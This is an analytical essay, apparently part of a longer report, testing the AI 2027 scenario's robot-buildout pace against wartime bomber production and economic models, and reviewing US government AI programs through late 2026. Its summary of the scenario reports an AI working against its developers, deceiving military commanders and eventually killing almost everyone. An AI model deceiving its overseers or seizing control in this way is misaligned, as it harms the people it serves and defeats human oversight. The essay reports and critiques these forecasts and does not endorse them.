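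*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material as a story. They describe it as a forecast and say it "is not a recommendation or exhortation". They also wrote a more hopeful second ending, but warned in an appendix that they wouldn't aim for that one either. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario is therefore about whether fast mobilization can and will happen, not whether it should.

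### Robots in 2028

The story splits in October 2027, after OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its best model is working against them. In the "race" ending, a committee of executives and officials votes to keep using the model. Its successor, Agent-5, convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries then create special economic zones, where the government waives regulations and an AI plans production.

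Wall Street puts trillions of dollars into the zones, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. They build the first factories while Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones make some consumer goods and some weapons, but use most of their capacity to expand. By the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month.

This is the start of an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories and physical growth accelerates. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the zones would double in size in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and faster while they can buy from the ordinary economy. Over a few years, growth in their story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would cut the modern economy's doubling time from roughly 20 years to between seven and eight months (20 ÷ 10^1.5 = 0.63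 years). By early 2030, factories and robots fill the zones and large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030, the AI kills almost everyone because people are in the way.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts the suspect model down and loses its lead over DeepCent. The president responds with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents give some orders priority and allocate materials for national defense. He uses it to close the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five main American competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. Closing a company's competitors goes far beyond giving its orders priority. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in a footnote that the move works only because the companies' leaders cooperate. Instead of suing, they accept token payments and places in the merged project.

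OpenBrain then buys factories. By February 2028 it is worth $10 trillion, so it could pay for them with a fraction of one percent of its shares. The United States builds about a million cars a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of its car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month, if the plants made one robot for every car they used to make. They project a million robots a month by mid-2028, counting humanoids, self-driving vehicles and assembly-line machines.

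In 1942 the government ordered car makers to stop making cars. In the slowdown ending, car makers sell their factories willingly because they expect huge profits, and the government uses its wartime powers on AI companies instead. Industrial output grows faster in this ending than in the race ending. OpenBrain takes about five months from its first factory purchases to reach the output that the race ending reaches a year after superintelligence. This is hard to explain, because OpenBrain's AI in February 2028 is weaker than the race ending's Agent-5 was in December 2027.

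### Three years into one

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Alexander explained where the pace came from. The fastest conversion the team could find was the American switch from cars to bombers, which he said took about three years from the decision to a rate of one bomber an hour. He called the process "kind of a comedy of errors". He argued that superintelligences would be better at logistics and that an arms race with China would keep the government helpful, so they might do it three times as fast, in about a year, if everything went right. A footnote in the scenario has the conversion going about five times as fast, which would make it about seven months.

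Alexander identifies the plant as Willow Run in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He attributes its speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. He expects superintelligences to have all of these. Investors would want to fund them, governments would fear falling behind China, and factories would be easy to buy. In 2025, he argues, OpenAI was already worth more than every American car company except Tesla combined, and could have bought Ford the next day. A high valuation isn't cash, so OpenAI would have had to pay in shares, but his point holds for a company worth $10 trillion.

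Even so, Alexander says he is skeptical of the one-year figure, though he can cite only "vague heuristics" against it. On the podcast, he gave about a 20 percent chance that events would move as fast as they do in the scenario. He explained that the pace is Kokotajlo's estimate and that his own median is slower.

His figure of three years for Willow Run is about right, since Ford took 39 months to go from the first sketch to building nearly one bomber per working hour. But Ford built the plant from scratch instead of converting a car factory, so Willow Run is better evidence of how long a good manufacturer needs to learn to make a complicated new product than of how long a conversion takes.

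Ford took about 17 months to get from the sketch to the first bomber, and another 22 to approach the target rate. An AI that avoided every mistake in those last 22 months would still have needed about 17 months to finish the first airplane. To fit the whole process into twelve months, it would also have to build and tool the plant much faster. Buying an existing plant avoids most of the construction but less of the tooling, because a line that stamps car doors needs different equipment to assemble robot arms.

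Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centers in about a tenth of the usual time. They treat this as evidence that one determined manager can speed up construction, but they discount it heavily and note that they would otherwise project much faster growth.

### Bombers and robots in numbers

American heavy bomber output grew 156-fold in the three years from 1940 to 1943, doubling every 4.9 months on average. The table shows how quickly robot output would have to double to reach a million a month in one year (three times wartime speed) or 7.2 months (five times). *AI 2027* doesn't give a starting figure for monthly robot output, so the table uses three possible ones.

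| Robots a month at the start | Growth needed | Doubling time over 12 months | Doubling time over 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000-fold | 1.2 months | 0.7 months |
| 6,400 | 156-fold, the same as heavy bombers | 1.6 months | 1.0 month |
| 100,000 | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.2 months |

A starting rate of 6,400 robots a month is about 77,000 a year. People had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total by May 2025, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. An industry of that size by early 2028 is believable, especially since the scenario also counts other kinds of robots. If it then grew as fast as bomber production did, production would reach a million robots a month in early 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues put this at least two years earlier and attribute the difference to management by AI.

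The quantity itself isn't absurd. American factories already make a million cars a month, and a human-sized robot needs much less metal than a car.

It is harder to believe that the AI could design the robots at the same time. The wartime plants mostly built aircraft that engineers had designed before Pearl Harbor, while the new designs in *AI 2027* are generations ahead of anything in production. Many of the design changes that delayed production at Willow Run came from combat experience that no manager could have had in 1941. New robots will also fail in ways that nobody predicted, and each fix could require new tools on the assembly line.

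Kokotajlo told Patel that the AIs would indeed be short of real-world experience, but would get it faster than people and learn more from each experiment. He also pointed out that several companies were already making humanoid robots in 2025, so the designers wouldn't start from nothing. Better simulations would also reduce the number of surprises on the factory floor, though it's hard to know by how much.

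### A million managers

Alexander models the AI manager on Musk at SpaceX. Musk presses his workers to speed up one part after another, but he is limited by the hours in his day. If a rocket's supply chain has 10,000 parts, a superintelligence could assign a full-time copy of itself to each. Kokotajlo expects something like a million copies, thinking 50 to 100 times as fast as people. In the scenario, the copies phone every supplier to track deliveries. They also watch workers through cameras and tell them how to install each piece of equipment.

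Managers of this kind could have fixed many of the problems of 1942, such as metal hoarding and too many high priority ratings. A planner who knew where every shipment was could surely do better than the War Production Board, which worked from quarterly estimates.

But no planner can install a machine tool before its maker has built it. Whether a threefold or fivefold speedup is realistic depends on how much of the wartime delay came from confusion rather than from waiting for equipment. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their factor of five accounts for bottlenecks, but they call it a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain about it.

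Patel doubted the comparison because he assumed that bombers were much less sophisticated than humanoid robots. Alexander replied that the bomber factories were also much less sophisticated than today's car factories. Patel added that SpaceX needed two decades of unexpected failures to get from a small rocket to a very large one, and that China grew quickly by copying technology that other countries already had, while superintelligences would have nobody to copy.

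Kokotajlo then asked Patel when robots could keep the economy going if every human died, assuming that superintelligence exists in early 2028 and the president strongly supports using it. Patel guessed 2040 or so, but said he would need to sit down with the numbers. Kokotajlo described their disagreement as ten years versus one, and thought they agreed on the underlying process, in which AIs learn by building things. The date matters a great deal in the race ending, because a hostile AI needs people to maintain its computers until robots can do it.

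Kokotajlo has continued to use the comparison. Rodriguez, who interviewed him for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, summarizes him as expecting a robot economy within months, starting with car factories being converted as they were in wartime.

### Factories that build factories

Converted car plants could produce the first million robots, but an industrial explosion also requires the robots and factories to reproduce themselves, which no wartime industry did. Wartime aircraft makers could grow fast because they drew workers, metal and machine tools from the rest of the economy, which grew far more slowly.

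Kokotajlo and colleagues support their one-year doubling time with what they call napkin math. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. They estimate the plant's weight from the Empire State Building, which has 2.77 million square feet of floor and weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot, Tesla's 4.5 million-square-foot plant would weigh about 590,000 tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in about five months. The calculation leaves out the factories that supply the steel, glass and electronics, and a robot economy would have to reproduce those factories too.

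Forethought's note, which Davidson and Hadshar describe as rough, divides an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work and AI tells them how. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Firms would become about three times as productive, since that is the current gap between top firms and the average. Output would double again as office workers moved to manual jobs after AI took over their old ones. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which they round to a tenfold increase in physical output.

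I doubt advice alone could achieve this. Some of the best firms do better because they own better machines, which other firms can't acquire by following instructions. Making ten times as many goods would also take roughly ten times as much steel and electricity. The wartime record is mixed. Output per worker rose in the aircraft plants, but on Field's figures, productivity fell in manufacturing as a whole.

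In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways:

- American manufacturers produce about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of physical capital, so they take about two years to produce the equivalent of their own plant. Management by AI might cut that by a factor of two to four.
- A robot that works day and night as well as a highly productive person does work worth about $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories, and building them in a hurry, raises this to between one and two years, and savings on human planners bring it back to about one.

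Both methods give roughly a year or less, although the appendix ends by estimating that the first doublings would take "a few years". The first method doesn't independently support *AI 2027*, because its figure falls from two years to one only when Davidson and Hadshar assume a speedup from AI management, much as Alexander did for bombers. Their historical examples fit two years better. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, and the most recent doubling in the world's robots took six.

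Growth then accelerates as robots get cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the doubling time halves. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. The total would stay under six years however many doublings followed, so physical limits would have to end the process.

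Nanotechnology, the third stage, uses machines that build on a very small scale. Davidson and Hadshar think such machines could double in number in days or weeks. They base this on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

The rate of acceleration comes from studies of how costs fell in other industries as output grew. Ilzetzki's warning about the wartime aircraft studies also applies here, because low costs can lead to high output as well as result from it.

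### An estimate that counts the suppliers

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a better estimate because it includes the whole supply chain. Damon Binder, who has a doctorate in physics and works at the grant maker Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. It suits this question well because military planners later used it to study how quickly industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

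Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work of production, and otherwise keeps the methods of 2017, the year of the latest detailed tables. He then applies a result from the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to calculate the fastest growth of an economy that reinvests everything it makes. On that path the economy satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the yearly output of each industry, Ax is the materials and services that the industries use up, Dx is the replacement of worn-out capital, and gKx is the new capital they need in order to grow at the rate g. The largest possible g is the maximum growth rate.

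When Binder includes the cost of robots and computer chips, his growth rate g is about 0.56 a year, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ 0.56, or 1.2 years. The doubling time stays well under two years after he allows for construction delays. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, growth would hardly slow, because they are a small part of total output. Today's economy grows far more slowly because nobody can manufacture workers to staff more factories. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out capital.

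Binder argues separately that AI will be able to do all this work, which the tables can't show. He says the hard part of robotics has always been control, because people have used remotely operated mechanical arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. He also thinks the robots would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour earns back its cost in six weeks.

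### Electricity comes last

The economy couldn't switch to this growth path at once, because it makes too few of the goods that go into making other goods. Binder models the transition with 71 broad industries and an imaginary planner who invests for the fastest growth while keeping consumption at today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since these are a small part of the economy now. Energy takes the longest, because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital.

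| Setting | Doubling time at full speed | Energy output doubles | Quadruples | Reaches eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labor is free | 1.2 years | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and chips at estimated cost | 1.3 years | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Same costs, with all equipment running day and night | 1.0 year | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The later columns count time from full automation, on the assumption that new plants start producing immediately. With realistic construction delays, the first doubling takes about four years in the day-and-night setting too.

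Growth is much faster in *AI 2027*. In the race ending, robots and factories have spread over large parts of the ocean a little more than two years after superintelligence. In Binder's model, energy output hasn't doubled by then in any of the three settings. Better management can't explain the gap, because Binder's planner already makes no mistakes, so Agent-5 would also need much better technology. Binder agrees that technology would improve and calls his estimate conservative for that reason, but he doesn't predict how soon.

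The two forecasts are closer on robots alone. Binder forecasts about 20 million robots after four years, while *AI 2027* reaches a rate of 12 million a year after one. Binder checks his figure against work by the research institute Epoch AI, which looked at the supply of parts for humanoid robots and found 5 to 15 million robots a year plausible by 2030 if demand jumped. The rate in *AI 2027* falls within that range but comes earlier.

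Binder's model also suggests that converting old factories matters less than the wartime comparison implies. He lets the planner tear down existing buildings and machines to reuse their components, and finds that this brings the doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most. Most existing capital either produces things people still need or consists of housing and shops, which are little use for making machines. Car plants could build the first robots, as they built tanks and aircraft engines in the war, but they wouldn't generate the electricity.

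Nor does the model require a wartime level of commitment. In a simplified version, investors put a share s of national output each year into an automated sector that grows at the rate g and needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output. Total output doubles after

t = ln(1 + gk ÷ s) ÷ g

years. Putting in 13 percent, roughly what the United States already spends on physical capital, gives a doubling in about five years. Putting in a tenth of one percent gives about twelve. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 costs only seven years, because the automated sector's own growth soon outweighs the money that started it. If AI can really do all the work, then, a government doesn't have to mobilize the economy for an industrial explosion to happen. A mobilization would bring it forward.

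### Where the plans are too smooth

Almost nothing goes wrong in the factories of *AI 2027*. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks slow China's AI research by as much as 40 percent, but the robot plants stay on schedule. Willow Run ran late despite all its advantages, and a real robot buildout on this scale would probably include bad batches of parts, fires, strikes and at least one popular robot design that wears out in three months.

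Binder's planner is even less realistic in this respect, since it knows in advance exactly what every industry will need. His tables also average over many different products. Even with four hundred industries, one line can include both ordinary pumps and a specialized pump that only one company makes. A shortage of the specialized pump could stop a factory while the totals show plenty of pumps.

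Binder answers some of these objections. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. He is also not very worried about raw materials, because mining is only about one percent of output and even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. But cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels altogether would double closer to every two years than every year.

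His reply about labor assumes the displaced workers can learn the remaining task, which is doubtful if that takes years of training. The reply also doesn't apply to scarce equipment. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of factory or machine could delay everything else if its cost fell more slowly than the rest. Nobody has measured this well. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the research on robot doubling times as "a nascent literature", and the existing estimates use averages for whole industries and include little about waiting times for particular machines.

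Kokotajlo defended the story to Patel by arguing that it would still hold up after a good deal of delay. He said it requires a robot economy that can do without people, but doesn't require the more exotic inventions to arrive on time. That is reasonable, but a delay to the robot economy itself would matter much more. If building that economy took ten years, people would have ten years to notice a hostile AI and turn it off.

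### Is wartime speed a floor or a ceiling?

Alexander argues that if officials and car executives could manage the change in three years while making obvious mistakes, a superintelligence should need less time. This is a good argument about management, but Willow Run also had a customer that paid its costs and took every bomber it made, as well as metal and workers freed by the shutdown of car production. Those advantages make the wartime record closer to a best case for human managers, and a superintelligence without them could manage far better than Ford's managers did and still take longer.

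A shortage of workers held back the war economy once the idle labor of the 1930s was used up. If robots can do the work and build more robots, that limit disappears, and Binder's one-year doubling of an entire economy becomes possible, even though nothing like it happened in the 1940s.

The bomber comparison is most useful for the year or two before robots can replace factory workers. In *AI 2027*, people with phones and headsets build the first robot plants. These workers would need training, housing and a reason not to quit, as Ford's workers did. Alexander notes that the wartime government built a bomber plant in the middle of nowhere and had to build homes for the workers at the same time.

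## Has the US government set up an AI project on the wartime model?

By early December 2026, the US government had not publicly set up an AI project on the wartime model, although officials had been comparing AI to the Manhattan Project for two years. Since any program can borrow the name, it helps to check each one for four features of the original:

- **Central command:** one office directs the work and the laboratories that do it.
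- **Pooled compute:** the chips serve one effort instead of several competing ones.
- **Public money:** Congress pays for most of it.
- **A single technical goal:** the program exists to build AGI or superintelligence.

The Manhattan Project had all four, if its plants and scientists count as the equivalent of chips. Aschenbrenner's "Project" would have them too, since it would merge the leading laboratories and spend trillions of public dollars on superintelligence.

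### The China commission's proposal

The comparison entered official language through the annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The report, published on November 19, 2024, five months after "Situational Awareness", contained 32 recommendations. In the first, according to MeriTalk, the Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

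The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and added that they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part describes AGI, but the second describes superintelligence. The people running a crash program need to know which they are building, because the two could differ greatly in cost and danger. Groves did not have this problem, because it would be obvious whether the bomb had exploded.

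The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest under the Defense Production Act's priority system, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others. Despite its name, the proposal looked more like aircraft procurement than like Los Alamos, because it had public money and a single goal but didn't put anyone in charge of the companies or require them to share their chips.

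Giving a DX rating, the top priority, to everything that goes into AI could repeat a problem from 1942, when the government gave out high priority ratings so widely that they lost much of their value. Chips, transformers and cooling equipment would all have first claim on factories that also supply the military.

The Commission's evidence was thin. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its judgment that the US and China were "neck and neck", but that referred to emerging technologies in general, and the leader varied by field. It doesn't show that China had a crash program for AGI. The Commission also offered nothing like the MAUD report's calculations, so Congress would have had to fund the program without an estimate of the compute, the cost or the date.

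Governments sometimes act on weak evidence about a rival. American officials greatly overestimated the German bomb program, and their fear of it helped start the Manhattan Project. But they also had a technical case for building a bomb, and the United States was soon at war.

Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the recommendation with Axios (2025) that February. Axios described politicians in both parties as eager to beat China but not very interested in regulating AI companies. Politicians with those preferences can easily support contracts and subsidies but have less reason to support a government takeover of the laboratories.

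### The later reports

USCC's *Recommendations* lists ten key recommendations for 2025, and none of the nine public ones repeats the proposal for an AGI program. On AI, the Commission wanted officials to track advanced chips and to let Chinese customers rent computing power through the cloud instead of buying the most powerful chips. Its nearest equivalent to a crash program was "Quantum First", a national goal of useful quantum computing by 2030 in code-breaking and code-making, drug discovery and materials science.

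The tenth key recommendation is classified. The Commission says only that it concerns advanced technology competition between the United States and China, so it could involve AI.

The Commission's next report, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on November 18, 2, 2026, and has a chapter on China's efforts to control every layer of AI technology. Schriver was chair and Kuiken vice chair by then, so a loss of influence on their part doesn't explain the change of emphasis. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report's 30 recommendations, describes two main proposals on AI and chips, neither of them an AGI program. One would require independent security reviews before organizations used Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) for certain sensitive purposes.

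The other proposal is closer to the war economy. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales didn't take advanced wafers, fast memory or chip packaging that American customers needed. Officials would be protecting domestic users' access to scarce components, a weaker version of what the War Production Board did with steel and copper. They wouldn't decide which American company got the components or what it did with them.

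### The Energy Department's claim to the name

The Department of Energy has a better claim to the comparison than most, because it inherited the wartime laboratories. In April 2025 it listed 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centers, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global AI race "the next Manhattan Project". The Department repeated the phrase on social media in May and promised that the United States would win. In July it selected four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium.

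The resemblance doesn't go much further. In the 1940s the government paid for the plants at Oak Ridge, decided what they would make and owned the product. The Department's 2025 plan invited private developers to build data centers on federal land and offered help with power and permits, but the Department wouldn't direct their research or combine their chips. Apart from the public contribution of land, the plan had none of the four features.

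Federal land might make a data center easier to guard, but not necessarily secure enough for a superintelligence project. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consulting firm Gladstone AI concluded that the leading American AI data centers were vulnerable to both sabotage and theft. They had spent about a year on the subject and visited a large company's data center with former special forces personnel. They withheld the details of one attack that might cost about $20,000 and put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year.

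The Harrises also found that many important data center components come mostly or entirely from China. A spy agency could tamper with this equipment before it arrives, which guards can't prevent. Replacing the equipment and finding suppliers elsewhere both take time. Edouard Harris warned that companies might end up with dozens of sites that nobody could bring up to the required security level.

The Harrises took no position on whether the government should launch a project. But if they are right, Aschenbrenner's timetable is harder to meet than his account of a merger suggests. Officials could bring a few hundred researchers to a guarded site within weeks, but guarding an existing data center wouldn't make it safe if its hardware was the problem. Groves built Oak Ridge from the ground up, and a government that had to build its data centers that way would need to begin well before the year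 it wanted to train a superintelligence. It would also have to choose between using Chinese parts and accepting a delay, just when officials were most anxious to move quickly.

The evidence for some of these claims is hard to check because the Harrises redacted the details. But their findings are more useful for planning a government project than general comparisons with 1942, because they identify equipment that someone would have to replace.

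### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order is the clearest use of the comparison in a formal presidential document, and unlike the Commission's recommendation, it created a program.

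The Genesis Mission is meant to speed up science with AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the Energy Department's central task is to build a shared platform that includes federal computing resources. Scientists would use it to train specialized models on government data, design experiments and, in some cases, run them with robots. In Rigzone's *Trump Issues EO to Launch DOE Led Genesis Mission*, Darío Gil, the Department's under secretary for science, called the plan a "closed-loop system" that would double the productivity of research and development.

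Wright was to run the Mission, while the president's science adviser coordinated the other agencies. The Department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The order lets the Department make research agreements with private companies, but gives it no authority to direct their work or take their chips.

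This is a form of central command, but only over the government's own laboratories, and the pooled compute is limited to federal machines and whatever companies agree to provide. The effort also has twenty challenges rather than a single goal. Groves's organization could judge every plant and laboratory by whether it brought the bomb closer, whereas a fusion project and a drug project can both succeed without having much to do with each other. None of the challenges requires the government to build AGI.

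The order also supplied no money, since only Congress can do that. In December 2025 the Department announced investments of a little more than $320 million for the Mission. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, over six times as much, even before adjusting for eighty years of inflation. The $320 million isn't the Mission's full lifetime cost, and it excludes the laboratories and supercomputers the Department already had. Even so, it is enough for a substantial science program but far too little for the project Aschenbrenner has in mind.

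The Genesis Mission's real precedent is the Energy Department's long practice of building large scientific machines and letting many research groups use them. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that officials compared the Mission's scale with both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program, but neither is a good match. Sharing machines this way may be a better way to speed up science than a crash program, which would concentrate on one result and neglect the rest.

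### A voluntary accord and a task force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the agreement is voluntary and the government can't enforce it in court.

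"Super intelligence" was Trump's preferred new name for AI in general, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so the accord's title doesn't mean the government had adopted superintelligence in the stricter sense as a goal. The companies kept their own laboratories, chips and research plans. The accord is almost the reverse of The Project, because it leaves the companies to police themselves.

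On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

The Force coordinates policy and isn't a military unit, despite its name. Trump told it to consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role of the federal government, and it won't work as a research laboratory. The deadline is February 1, 2027, if the 120 days are counted from the announcement.

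Clayton's appointment supports the mildest version of Aschenbrenner's forecast, in which superintelligence becomes mainly a national security matter. The president chose the head of the intelligence agencies rather than his science adviser or commerce secretary, and Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high". But the Force's membership also covers consumer protection and government hiring, which would be unusual priorities for a secret weapons program.

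The Advisory Committee on Uranium of October 1939 is a closer wartime comparison. Clayton has far more power than anyone on that committee had, though his first assignment is similar. Roosevelt approved full production about three years and two months after the committee first met. The same interval from October 2026 would end in December 2029, after Aschenbrenner's window closes. If the Force instead corresponds to Roosevelt's instructions to Bush in October 1941, the equivalent approval would come in late December 2027, inside the window. We can't choose between these dates from the history alone, because the choice depends on how convinced the officials of 2026 are.

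### How the programs compare

| Program | Central command | Pooled compute | Public money | Single technical goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes, under Groves from 1942 | Yes, with plants and scientists in place of chips | About $2 billion | An atomic bomb |
| Commission's 2024 proposal | Not specified | No | Yes, with no amount given | AGI |
| Energy Department sites, 2025 | No | No | Mainly land | No |
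| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Only over federal laboratories | Mostly federal machines | Over $320 million announced in December 2025 | No, at least 20 challenges |
| White House Accord, 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Coordinates agencies | No | None announced | No, its first task is a report |

Only the Commission's proposal named AGI as its goal, and Congress didn't adopt it. The Genesis Mission is the existing program closest to the wartime model, but it has a different purpose.

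This comparison can't rule out a secret program, and the Commission's classified recommendation shows that governments still keep some technology plans secret. But a secret effort to build superintelligence would be difficult to hide for long, because it would need huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and some of the best-known researchers in a small field. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb. People would probably notice sooner if several hundred AI researchers left San Francisco for a secret project.

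### A spy scandal and a new Congress

Aschenbrenner thought that the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories might push the government into action. A similar case in the fall of 2026 involved chips instead of a laboratory. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recount a *New York Times* report that US intelligence officials had concluded a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She was reportedly close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips into China.

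The US government reacted quickly. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies on November 23, and leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. Members of Congress also planned investigations. Huang resigned but returned after Trump pressed the board to reinstate him. As Lau and colleagues tell it, the scandal led to calls for tighter export controls and more oversight, not for nationalizing research. This shows that officials can respond forcefully to espionage without taking over development, though it is only one case, and the theft of weights from a leading laboratory might cause a stronger reaction.

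Licensing records released during the scandal showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. A government preparing for the effort Aschenbrenner describes would want those chips for itself, or at least want to keep them from China.

In a joint report of November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses were already using Chinese open-weight models widely, because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. Its chairmen compared the situation with the spread of Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove.

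The lesson of the Huawei story is very different from that of the Manhattan Project. The danger is that customers will depend on a rival's cheap product, so the remedy is a competitive alternative that they want to buy. The committee's first group of recommendations is called "Build the American Alternative". An open-weight model has to be published to be useful, while The Project would keep its weights behind several layers of guards. A government could pursue both policies with different models, but promoting open-weight models does nothing to bring about a guarded project of that kind.

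Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November election and will take control in January 2027. Some of their early proposals would regulate private AI development, including the training of AI by other AI systems. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones with little human involvement. Unlike The Project, her bill would leave AI development to companies and have the government inspect it.

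### Aschenbrenner's timetable so far

Much of the period that Aschenbrenner's political forecast covers is still ahead.

| Forecast | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026 to 2027 | Happened early, in November 2024 |
| Officials become frightened and treat AI as an urgent security matter | 2026 to 2027 | Partly happened, with the intelligence director leading a task force |
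| The government directs development instead of only regulating it | Late 2026 to 2028 | Has not happened, but still has two years |
| The leading laboratories merge and move to a secure site | By 2028 | Has not happened and isn't yet due |
| Congress appropriates trillions of dollars | By 2028 | Has not happened and isn't yet due |

Aschenbrenner correctly expected the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI to reach Washington, which seemed much less likely in June 2024. It arrived sooner than he predicted and for a different reason. He expected frightening demonstrations to persuade officials that they needed a project, but the Commission proposed one before any such demonstration, mainly because of competition with China. The proposal led to no program. Early talk of a Manhattan Project is therefore weak evidence that his chain of events is under way.

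The second row is harder to score because "frightened" isn't a precise prediction. The accord and the Force suggest the White House felt it had to respond to public and official concern. But a government frightened enough to nationalize research would not normally begin with a voluntary agreement and a 120-day report.

The remaining predictions could still come true on time. Under the ordinary budget process, money for a project that began by 2028 would most naturally appear in the budget for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. The president would normally propose that budget in early 2027, around the time the Force finishes its report. A request for a large national training cluster would be the first strong sign that Aschenbrenner was right. Without such a request, the forecast could still come true, because Congress can act much faster in an emergency, as it did during Covid. But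 it would then depend on a sudden shock and on a government that could begin with almost no preparation.

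## Is the AI buildout already larger than the Manhattan Project?

The AI buildout is already larger than the Manhattan Project when measured by money. The US government hasn't funded an AI project on the wartime scale, but private companies now spend at least twice as large a share of American output on AI as the Manhattan Project used in its most expensive year. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, said in August 2026 that the buildout had "dwarfed" the Manhattan Project, according to Lightsource, a company blog that covered his talk.

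Many claims that the AI buildout is larger than the Manhattan Project compare unlike things. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo*, for example, compares global AI investment with the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project, the Apollo moon program and the International Space Station. One would expect a worldwide industry to outspend three programs, and the wartime US economy was far smaller than today's. A fair comparison would measure the same kind of spending, in the same country, over the same length of time.

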